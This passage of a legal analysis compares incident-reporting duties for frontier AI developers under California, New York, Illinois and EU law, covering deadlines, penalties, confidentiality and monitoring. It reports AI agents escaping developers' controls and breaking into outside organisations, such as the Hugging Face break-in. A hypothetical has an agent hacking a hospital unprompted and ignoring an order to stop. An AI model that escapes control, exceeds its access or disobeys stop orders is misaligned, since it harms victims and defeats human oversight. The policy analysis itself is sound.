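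Illinois sets the hardest test for a federal standard to meet. The standard must also require independent audits of developers' risk assessments and incident reporting, and its requirements must be substantially equivalent to Illinois's own or stricter. A federal rule that dealt only with incident reports could satisfy California and New York, but not Illinois. However, a standard that met Illinois's test would count as compliance with the whole Act, so it would replace more there than in the other two states.

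No state appears to have recognised a federal standard yet, and the federal government has set little that a state could recognise. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. It presents federal requirements for audits and incident reports as a further step that the administration might take.

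California alone has another federal exception. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade a developer to reveal anything about a model's use, the developer could argue that it had no duty to tell Cal OES about an incident during that work. A contract that did not mention state reporting would not create a conflict.

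### Who can read a report

Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states, so journalists, researchers and victims can't obtain them by request. The California Legislature justified this by finding that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is reasonable during an attack and weaker two years later, when the developer has fixed the problem, but the exemption has no end date.

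The exemptions cover reports to the designated state offices, so a developer that sends a 24-hour warning to a city police department has to rely on whatever other law protects police records. None of the three Acts bars the use of a report in court or against the company that filed it. A developer may therefore worry that an honest report will become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to write as little as the form allows.

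California and Illinois permit officials to send reports to the governor, the state legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sending one, the officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. New York gives DIGIT more freedom. DIGIT can share a report with "other governmental entities", taking into account factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing risk, and may decide how much weight to give trade secrets.

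DIGIT must also consider sending reports to New York's Attorney General. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every report directly.

None of these lists includes the victim or other AI companies. If a developer reports that an agent exploited a weakness in software that 500 hospitals use, none of the Acts requires the state to warn the hospitals. Officials could use the information to prepare a general warning, but they have no express duty to do that either. This is a serious omission if the aim of reporting is to prevent the same failure elsewhere.

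*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports with other states. Narayan argued that some of the most serious risks may arise before a model reaches the public, inside AI companies, where developers sometimes use more advanced models with fewer safeguards. Most states have no frontier AI law, so a report from New York might be the only one they see.

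New York's broad permission to share reports supports the proposal, but it is discretionary, so another state could not insist on receiving them. Confidentiality is harder to secure, because New York can exempt a shared report from its own public records law but not from Ohio's or Texas's. Before sending anything, DIGIT would need to know that the receiving state could keep it confidential.

The public will have to rely on annual reports containing "anonymized and aggregated information". Cal OES must begin producing these in January 2027, DIGIT in January 2028 and the Illinois agency by January 2029. Only New York and Illinois must include any changes to the law that they recommend. All three must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or a developer's cybersecurity.

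Keeping companies anonymous may be difficult because only a handful train frontier models and very few incidents qualify. If California received one report in a year, and newspapers had already covered a large AI attack, readers could easily guess which company filed it. Cal OES might respond by publishing little more than the number of reports, which would still be useful because it would show whether the duty had produced any.

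### Penalties, and the developers that escape them

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty over a failure to report. Under SB 53, the penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same limits.

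A developer that concealed one incident from all three states could therefore owe at most $3 million, or $7 million if it had already violated the New York and Illinois laws. None of the Acts makes each day of delay a separate violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until the 2026 amendment cut both by 90%.

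Large frontier developers and their affiliates take in more than $500 million a year, so even a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of their revenue. Admitting that its model was used in a billion-dollar attack could cost a company far more in lawsuits and lost customers, so the fine alone gives it little reason to report. A public lawsuit by an attorney general would add bad publicity and might force the company to disclose the incident anyway, but only if the state found out about it.

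In all three states, the reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty provisions cover only a "large frontier developer". A smaller company that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under the Act. This gap matters most for a well-funded start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue. A subsidiary of a rich company could still be penalized, because its affiliates' revenue is counted with its own.

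California's Attorney General may also be able to use the state's Unfair Competition Law against a smaller developer. That law prohibits unlawful business practices and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. A court could treat a failure to report as an unlawful practice. A $2,500 penalty would hardly deter a company able to train a frontier model, but a court order to file the report might be useful.

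No state appears to have penalised a developer for failing to report. New York and Illinois could not have done so by December 2026, because their reporting requirements had not taken effect. In California, there may have been no penalties because no reportable incident has occurred, because developers have reported properly, or because nobody has noticed a failure. Outsiders can't tell which, because the reports are confidential.

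### False statements

A developer that talks about an incident without reporting it may also break a rule against misleading statements. All three states forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

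A company could violate the ban on false statements by telling reporters that its agents have never escaped its controls while its staff are investigating an escape that could have killed hundreds of people. This could be a violation even if nobody was hurt and the escape was not a reportable incident. The ban would probably not apply if the company had refused to comment.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover every lie about hacking. If a developer falsely denied that a customer had used its model to write phishing emails, the statement would probably not concern catastrophic risk. The ban applies to smaller developers too, but, as with reporting, the penalty provisions don't cover them.

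### How a state could learn of an unreported incident

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer's records, so California may depend on employees to reveal an incident that their employer has concealed. The employees whom SB 53 protects, such as an engineer who guards model weights, can report a violation of the Act to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague authorized to investigate, and their employer may not punish them for it. This protection extends to staff at smaller developers, even though the Act provides no penalty when those developers fail to report an incident.

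If an employee sues in California and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees, and can temporarily stop the retaliation while the case continues.

Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to complain anonymously. They must update the employee who complained on the investigation every month, and share the complaint with directors and officers, except those it accuses, at least once a quarter.

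SB 53 does not list Cal OES among the authorities that a protected employee can tell. An engineer who used Cal OES's public reporting website would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to government agencies, so telling the Attorney General is safer. Illinois avoided this problem by listing its emergency agency. Like California, Illinois requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel, but its Act lacks California's rules on legal fees and the burden of proof.

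Employees in New York have no such protection under the RAISE Act. They may still have rights under the state's general labour law, but the Act does not require developers to explain those rights or set up an anonymous channel.

From 2028, Illinois's independent auditors will provide another, indirect check on large developers. They will examine compliance with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks, published information and false statements, but the duty to report incidents is in a different part. The Act doesn't require auditors to search for unreported incidents. However, a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor who tested that process might find an incident that the company never reported.

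### Attempts to enforce safety rules by other routes

The first prominent allegation that a company had violated SB 53 concerned a safety framework, not an unreported incident. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied violating the law and said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods.

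The Midas Project could make this accusation because OpenAI had published its framework and information about the model. An outside group trying to show that a company concealed an attack has no comparable documents. It also could not sue for a penalty under SB 53, only urge the Attorney General to act.

In November 2026, four advocacy groups tried a broader approach. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, joined by Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups cite a series of unprompted attacks and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent more. They are asking the San Francisco Superior Court for an injunction, an order controlling what the companies do.

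Private plaintiffs can sometimes use California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes, including statutes that give them no right to sue. The New York and Illinois AI laws state that they create no private right to sue. California's SB 53 allows only the Attorney General to seek its penalties but has no similar statement, so a private plaintiff could argue that failing to report an incident is an unlawful business practice.

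That argument faces two obstacles. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and it is hard to show that a missing report, rather than the attack, caused a loss. A developer would also argue that legislators meant to exclude everyone else when they gave enforcement to the Attorney General. The plaintiff could answer that SB 53 expressly preserves existing rights and remedies.

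A victim may have a more direct claim under California's computer-access law, which lets a computer's owner sue anyone who knowingly accessed it without permission and caused damage or loss. The claim fits a criminal who directs a model at a hospital, but it fits the model's developer less well, especially if the model attacked without being prompted, because the developer can say that none of its staff knew about the break-in until later. The hospital might answer that the developer knowingly ran an agent that it had reason to expect would attack other systems, but knowing about a risk is different from knowing about a particular intrusion.

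If a court allowed such a case to proceed, the hospital could demand relevant evidence from the developer before trial. That might include the prompts, commands and account records that the state reporting forms do not require. But the hospital would first need to know which company's model was used in the attack, and the state would have no duty to disclose that.

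## What must be reported under the EU's AI Act and code of practice?

A developer must tell the EU's AI Office about an attack if its model directly or indirectly led to at least one death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to an irreversible breakdown of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The duty applies however closely a criminal was directing the model, so it covers much customer misuse that the three American states' laws leave out.

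It is less clear whether a developer must report a serious cyberattack that causes none of these harms. The AI Act's definition does not mention such attacks, but the code of practice gives companies five days to report them.

### The binding duty and the voluntary code

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report must contain.

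Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" counts as serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in any of these harms:

- someone's death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- disruption to how critical infrastructure is run, if it is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

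The code of practice supplies the detail about deadlines and contents that the Act lacks. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way of showing compliance with the Act. A developer that has not signed is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission by some other adequate means that it complies. It could therefore take seven days to submit a report for which the code allows five, if it could justify the delay.

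A developer that signs the code of practice but misses one of its deadlines has not automatically broken the law, but it would struggle to argue that a delay longer than it had agreed to was not "undue" under the Act. The Commission can fine developers for infringing the Act, and it takes their commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code of practice includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. They signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on incidents, so it made the same reporting commitments as the others. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the August list.

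The academics and other experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the most advanced.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models released on or after that date. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring earlier models into compliance, so an attack using one of those may not yet be reportable.

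### How serious the harm must be

The Act does not define "serious", and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the vague terms in the definition. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the most detailed official interpretation. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that this draft concerns a different duty. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to notify national authorities of serious incidents. Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), so the draft is evidence of how the Commission understands it, but it does not govern reports under Article 55.

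The Act's clause on critical infrastructure covers only disruptions that are both serious and irreversible, and the draft's interpretation of it is narrow. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a disruption is serious if it creates an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. It is irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure needs rebuilding or essential data such as patient records cannot be restored. If an attack cuts off a city's electricity for a day and engineers restore it without replacing anything, the disruption could endanger thousands of people and still fall outside this clause. The developer would have to report the attack only if it caused another listed harm, such as a serious injury.

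The draft also limits the fundamental rights clause to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. The theft of a whole country's medical records would probably qualify, but the theft of one person's password would not.

There appears to be no official guidance devoted to incident reports under Article 55. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models mostly explain which models and companies the rules cover. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets in detail another part of the code, which deals with who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The Commission has also said it was preparing further guidance on the AI Act, including on incident reporting for high-risk systems.

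### What a signatory must report

Commitment 9 of the code asks for nine items of information, "to the best of their knowledge":

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material that shows how the model was involved;
6. what the developer has done or intends to do in response;
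7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. an analysis of the root cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any failure or circumvention of safeguards;
9. any related patterns that the developer has noticed in monitoring the model, such as data on near misses.

Unlike the American states, the AI Office should therefore learn who the victim was and how the attack worked, if the developer knows, and whether the customer used a jailbreak. Signatories may redact what other EU law forbids them to disclose, which could include some of what a customer typed. If they lack some of the information, they must say so in the report.

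The initial report covers only the first seven items. Its deadline depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
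| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

An attack can belong in more than one row. The code does not specify which deadline applies then, but each deadline is the latest date allowed, so presumably the earliest one applies. On that reading, a cyberattack that kills a patient would have to be reported within five days. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the code does not explain.

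The developer must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Suppose a developer learns on March 1, 2027 that a customer used its model to shut down a hospital, and that a patient died. The initial report is due by March 6. If the developer files it on March 6, an update is due by April 3. If it resolves the incident on April 20, the final report is due by June 19.

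A signatory can report several similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the first. This would be useful in the case of the agent that breaks into 1,000 businesses, which American law probably excludes. In the EU, the developer would assess whether each business had suffered serious harm, and could then cover many of the break-ins in one report.

Signatories must keep the information they gather for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. They must also look for incidents, and consider near misses when they identify risks and reassess their safety measures. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It does not separately require signatories to report near misses, so the AI Office will usually learn of them only as background to a serious incident.

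### The Commission's reporting template

In early November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission wanted to make reporting consistent and help companies meet their commitments under the code. Article 55 does not require anyone to use the form.

The law firm act legal pointed out that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the code requires all three for any incident that takes more than a few weeks to resolve. An official with several reports about the same attack would have to work out their order from the contents.

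The code's signatories also recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argued that this wording matters most in doubtful cases, where a company has an incentive to decide that an event was not serious enough to report. The wording makes a report less embarrassing, but it wouldn't stop a victim from suing or the Commission from asking why the safeguards failed.

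### Is a serious cyberattack reportable if it causes no listed harm?

The five-day deadline applies when a model's involvement leads to "a serious cybersecurity breach", a phrase that does not appear in Article 3(49). The other three rows of the deadline table closely follow the Act's list of harms. The code therefore either adds a kind of serious incident or only sets a faster deadline for some incidents that were already reportable.

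The code's glossary supports the narrower reading, that a cyberattack is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Under the glossary, if Article 3 of the Act defines a term used in the code, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation, and Article 3 defines "serious incident". On this reading, the row on cybersecurity shortens the deadline for reporting such an attack. If an attack does serious damage to property, for example, the developer has five days to report it instead of fifteen.

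There are also good arguments that a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if none of the listed harms follows. The code lists such a breach alongside death and damage to property as something that a model's involvement can lead to, which suggests that the breach is a reportable outcome in itself. The code also gives the theft of model weights as an example. Such a theft rarely kills anyone or disables a power station, so the example would have little practical use if one of the listed harms had to follow. (The developer might count the theft as serious harm to its own property, but the Act does not make clear whether copying a file is harm of that kind.) Under its own terms, the code must also be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and early news of a major intrusion clearly serves that purpose.

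The stronger view is that the Act requires a report only when a listed harm has occurred. A voluntary code can explain how to meet a legal duty, but it cannot enlarge that duty, especially for a company that refused to sign. Signatories can cite the glossary in support of this view, but their position is harder because they have also promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The Commission could reasonably object that their reading leaves this promise with little effect.

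The clause on fundamental rights may narrow the gap. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and a thief who copies medical records violates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by handling them without a lawful basis. Article 3(49) does not specify who must commit the infringement, so a large theft of personal data arguably qualifies even if the insurer or hospital that held the data did nothing wrong. A developer could reply that the clause is about AI systems that violate people's rights, such as a biased recruitment tool, and that it would cover much ordinary crime if every large data theft qualified. That objection has some force, but the words "directly or indirectly" count against it.

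The table applies both views to five invented cases of customer misuse. Assuming the attackers directed the model throughout, none would be reportable in California, New York or Illinois.

| Facts | If a listed harm is necessary | If a serious breach is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal with a paid account shuts down a hospital's computers, and one patient dies. | Yes | Yes |
| A gang copies two million people's medical records from an insurer and damages nothing. | Probably, as a large-scale infringement of data protection rules | Yes |
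| Intelligence officers copy designs worth $75 million from each of 20 companies. | Uncertain, because the companies still have the designs | Yes |
| An intruder gains control of a power company's network, but engineers remove the intruder before anything happens. | No, this is a near miss | Probably |
| A teenager breaks into a bakery's website and changes the price of a cake. | No | No, the breach is not serious |

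The choice matters most in the spying and power company cases. A government would also particularly want to know about these attacks, since the same attackers may be inside other networks.

Legal commentators have mostly discussed the definition by looking at the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argued that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) also described the Act as not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry.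 Euractiv took this as a sign that the company might be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly.

### How far the model must have contributed

Under the AI Act, an incident need only have "directly or indirectly" led to the harm, whereas American law requires a developer's model to have "materially" contributed to a catastrophe. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 treated an incident as a cause if "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred" without it, and it also counted secondary effects.

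Suppose a model writes an email that persuades a hospital employee to reveal a password. Criminals later use the password and ordinary software to lock the hospital's records, and a patient dies. The model took no part in the final attack, but this attack would not have happened without the email, so the model indirectly led to the death. The words "in its concrete form" suggest that it doesn't matter whether the criminals could have written a good email themselves. If the model had only corrected the spelling in the ransom note, the developer would have nothing to report, because the patient would have died anyway.

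The AI Act also lacks the American exclusion for information that is available elsewhere. Public availability might affect whether the model caused the harm, but it would not settle that question.

Such a broad test could require reports about attacks where the model played a very small part. The code partly addresses this by matching the level of detail required to the severity of the incident. Signatories must report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm, even if they have not yet established that it did.

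Customer misuse probably counts as an incident "of an AI system" even when the model did exactly what its user asked. The definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning", so it must extend to some events in which nothing malfunctioned. The code also lists offensive hacking among the systemic risks that signatories must assess, and its eighth item covers how anyone got around the safeguards, which concerns misuse.

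The definition does not specify where the harm must occur. If a customer in Brazil uses a model to attack a Brazilian hospital, and the developer also sells that model in Europe, the wording could cover the attack. But the AI Office may have little interest in it, and the developer could argue that a law about the EU market was never meant to require reports of attacks elsewhere.

### Models used only inside a company

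If a developer has released a model in the EU, the duty also applies when its own staff use that model. An unprompted attack by an internal agent running on a public model is therefore reportable if it causes enough harm. The difficult cases involve models the developer has not yet released.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported doubt about how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it never released. Anselm Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that, for this reason, the break-in probably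 fell outside the reporting rules.

A European Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission compared such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

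The exception for real-world testing gives the Commission little help, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data outside a laboratory, which excludes an accidental escape. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its binding articles, offer the Commission a better argument. Recital 97 generally excludes models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. Both suggest that legislators did not want the most capable models to be exempt merely because they were still inside the company.

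Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 2(8) is explicit. The Commission would need to persuade a court that an agent breaking into another company is no longer part of a "testing" activity, whatever its developer intended. That reading is plausible, but no court has ruled on it. The code cannot remove an exemption from the Act because it is voluntary, even though its Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release.

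The American states avoid this problem because their definitions expressly cover a developer's own use of a frontier model.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duty through the AI Office, with powers that have no equivalent at Cal OES. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

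The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with at most $7 million for concealing one incident from all three American states. The EU also has no revenue threshold, so smaller frontier developers that are exempt from penalties in the states can be fined. To impose any fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

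A developer can be fined for obstructing the Commission even if it had no incident to report. Refusing a request for information is enough, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This power is useful where the definition of a reportable incident is unclear, because the Commission can ask about an attack without first proving that the developer should have reported it.

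Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must follow the procedure in its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, 2026. The developer can see the file and respond in writing to the preliminary findings. The same regulation lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. Unless the Commission looks further, the company whose model was involved provides the analysis of what went wrong.

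The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Andreas Mätzler, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, so an employee who knows of a concealed attack can report it directly.

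By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had also received the requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office first found the documents the two companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient. The requests followed the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. They covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

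In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission would already have known much of this if the companies had reported every incident in the form that the code prescribes. As of early December 2026, it had not announced any fine or any finding that a developer had broken the reporting rules.

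## When has a developer discovered an attack, and must it look for one?

A developer's reporting deadline starts when it learns of an incident, not when the incident happens. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, while California's statute refers to "discovering" the incident. Under the EU's code of practice, it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

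None of the three states directly requires a developer to look for attacks. The AI Act does require developers to keep track of serious incidents, and companies that signed the code have promised to monitor their models after release.

### What counts as knowing

The California Legislature did not define "discovering" in SB 53. The better reading is that a developer has discovered an incident once it has good grounds to think that one occurred. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, so legislators evidently expected some first reports to rest on incomplete information. A developer could still argue that it has made no discovery until it has established every part of the definition of an incident, including that someone was hurt and that the model was the cause.

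Under the enacted text, the reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an attack, although the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described reports as due "within 15 days of the incident". A developer that learns in 2028 about an attack in 2027 is therefore not already late.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the reporting period when a developer either makes "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. If these fall on different days, a developer might argue that "or" lets it choose the later one. That argument is weak, because it would let a developer postpone its report forever by never making a determination. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

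That test is partly objective, because the developer must know the facts but need not have drawn the right conclusion from them. If an investigator has both a transcript of a break-in and a letter from the hospital about injured patients, the 72 hours have started, even if managers insist the two are unconnected. But neither New York's law nor Illinois's covers facts that a developer should have known but didn't.

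The laws also leave open whose knowledge counts. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a junior analyst's discovery could start the reporting period before any lawyer hears of it. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Vivek Mohan of the law firm Gibson Dunn called internal procedures for passing incidents up to management a "day one" obligation. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster predicted that companies would struggle to meet the 72-hour deadline because they usually spend the first days in chaos, trying to work out what went wrong.

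A court would probably not treat an unread automated alert as knowledge of an attack, unless managers had arranged for nobody to read it.

In the EU, Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but does not specify when the delay begins. Under the European Commission's code, the reporting period begins when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A developer may know that its model was involved well before it knows that anyone was harmed, and the code does not clearly address that situation.

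### Four deadlines for one attack

Suppose that all four laws apply to a developer that has signed the code. A delivery company uses an agent running on the developer's frontier model to plan its routes. Although nobody asked it to, the agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down the pharmacy's computers. It keeps going after the customer orders it to stop. The developer learns about this in stages, each time at 9 a.m.:

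- Monday, May 3, 2027: an automated system flags some of the agent's commands as a possible break-in.
- Thursday, May 6: investigators confirm that the agent broke into a real hospital and ignored the order to stop.
- Sunday, May 9: the hospital tells the developer that three patients received the wrong drugs after the shutdown and are in intensive care.
- Tuesday, May 18: doctors establish that the shutdown caused the injuries, and the developer formally concludes that a critical safety incident occurred.

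| Law | When the deadline starts | When the report is due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | May 9, when the facts support a reasonable belief | Wednesday, May 12, 9 a.m. |
| New York | May 9, for the same reason | Wednesday, May 12, 9 a.m. |
| California | May 9, or May 18 if "discovering" requires proof | Monday, May 24, or Wednesday, June 2 |
| EU code of practice | May 6, or May 9 if the developer must also know of the harm | Tuesday, May 11, or Friday, May 14 |

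The alert on May 3 doesn't start a deadline, because a few suspicious commands don't show that anyone was hurt, or even that the network was real. An attorney general might argue that the developer had a reasonable belief by May 6, since shutting down a hospital pharmacy is likely to injure someone. That argument would be stronger if the agent had switched off ventilators. If patients are still in imminent danger when the hospital calls on May 9, the developer must also warn an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. the next day.

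The EU's five-day limit applies because the attack is a serious cybersecurity breach as well as a cause of injury. Read literally, the code starts the five days on May 6, when the developer knew that its model was involved. But if only the harms listed in the AI Act make an incident reportable, the five days should start on May 9, when the developer first had reason to suspect such a harm. Otherwise, if the hospital had waited until May 13 to call, the deadline would have passed before the developer knew about the patients. A cautious signatory would file by May 11, the earlier of the two deadlines.

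### How developers find out

Detection often begins with a classifier, a program that scores prompts and outputs for signs of misuse. If the score is high enough, the system can block the request or send the account to a human reviewer. Classifiers can flag a professional legitimately testing a client's network and miss a criminal who spreads an attack over many accounts.

An investigator can then examine the whole account and look for other accounts with the same payment details. Anthropic says that its Safeguards team includes threat intelligence specialists and that the team's work includes "identifying novel misuses and attacks".

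Other discoveries start outside the company. A security firm may find a developer's access key inside malicious software, or a victim, the police or a reporter may contact the developer. Developers may also warn each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement to share information about threats such as unauthorised access to frontier models, but found the details of its use unclear. The three state laws make tips slightly easier to send, because they require a frontier developer to publish a way to contact it when it releases a new model.

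If a criminal's AI agent encrypts a hospital's files, the developer's records may contain the command and a message confirming that it worked. But the statutory definitions depend on harm that the records won't show, such as cancelled operations, an injured patient or the cost of repairs.

A developer will therefore often learn of reportable harm from the victim or the news, perhaps weeks after its staff closed the account as a routine case of misuse. Somebody then has to connect that harm to the account. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois reduces this problem a little, because a developer can sometimes infer the harm from the commands.

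### Whether the law requires monitoring

The reporting provisions of the three state laws contain no duty to monitor. The nearest equivalent is the requirement that a large frontier developer write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company could apparently comply by writing that it considers reports from the public, and then reading the reports it receives.

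If a developer promises more than that, it has to keep the promise. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report an incident. A developer can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives developers an incentive to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

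New York requires the description to be "in detail", though Michael Atleson of DLA Piper told the Cybersecurity Law Report that those words may make no difference. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028, so for a year large developers there must report incidents without having to explain how they find them. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework in any of the three states.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code, describes monitoring in fairly general terms. OpenAI writes that it has "measures in place to monitor for and report on potential AI safety incidents" and may detect them through "automated monitoring, employee escalation, end-user feedback", notices from regulators or the press, and "review of on- or off-platform activity". Staff then assess the event's severity, investigate it and analyse whether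 the company must report it. The section on incidents sets no minimum amount of monitoring and no deadline for reading an alert, so an outsider would find it hard to show that OpenAI had fallen short.

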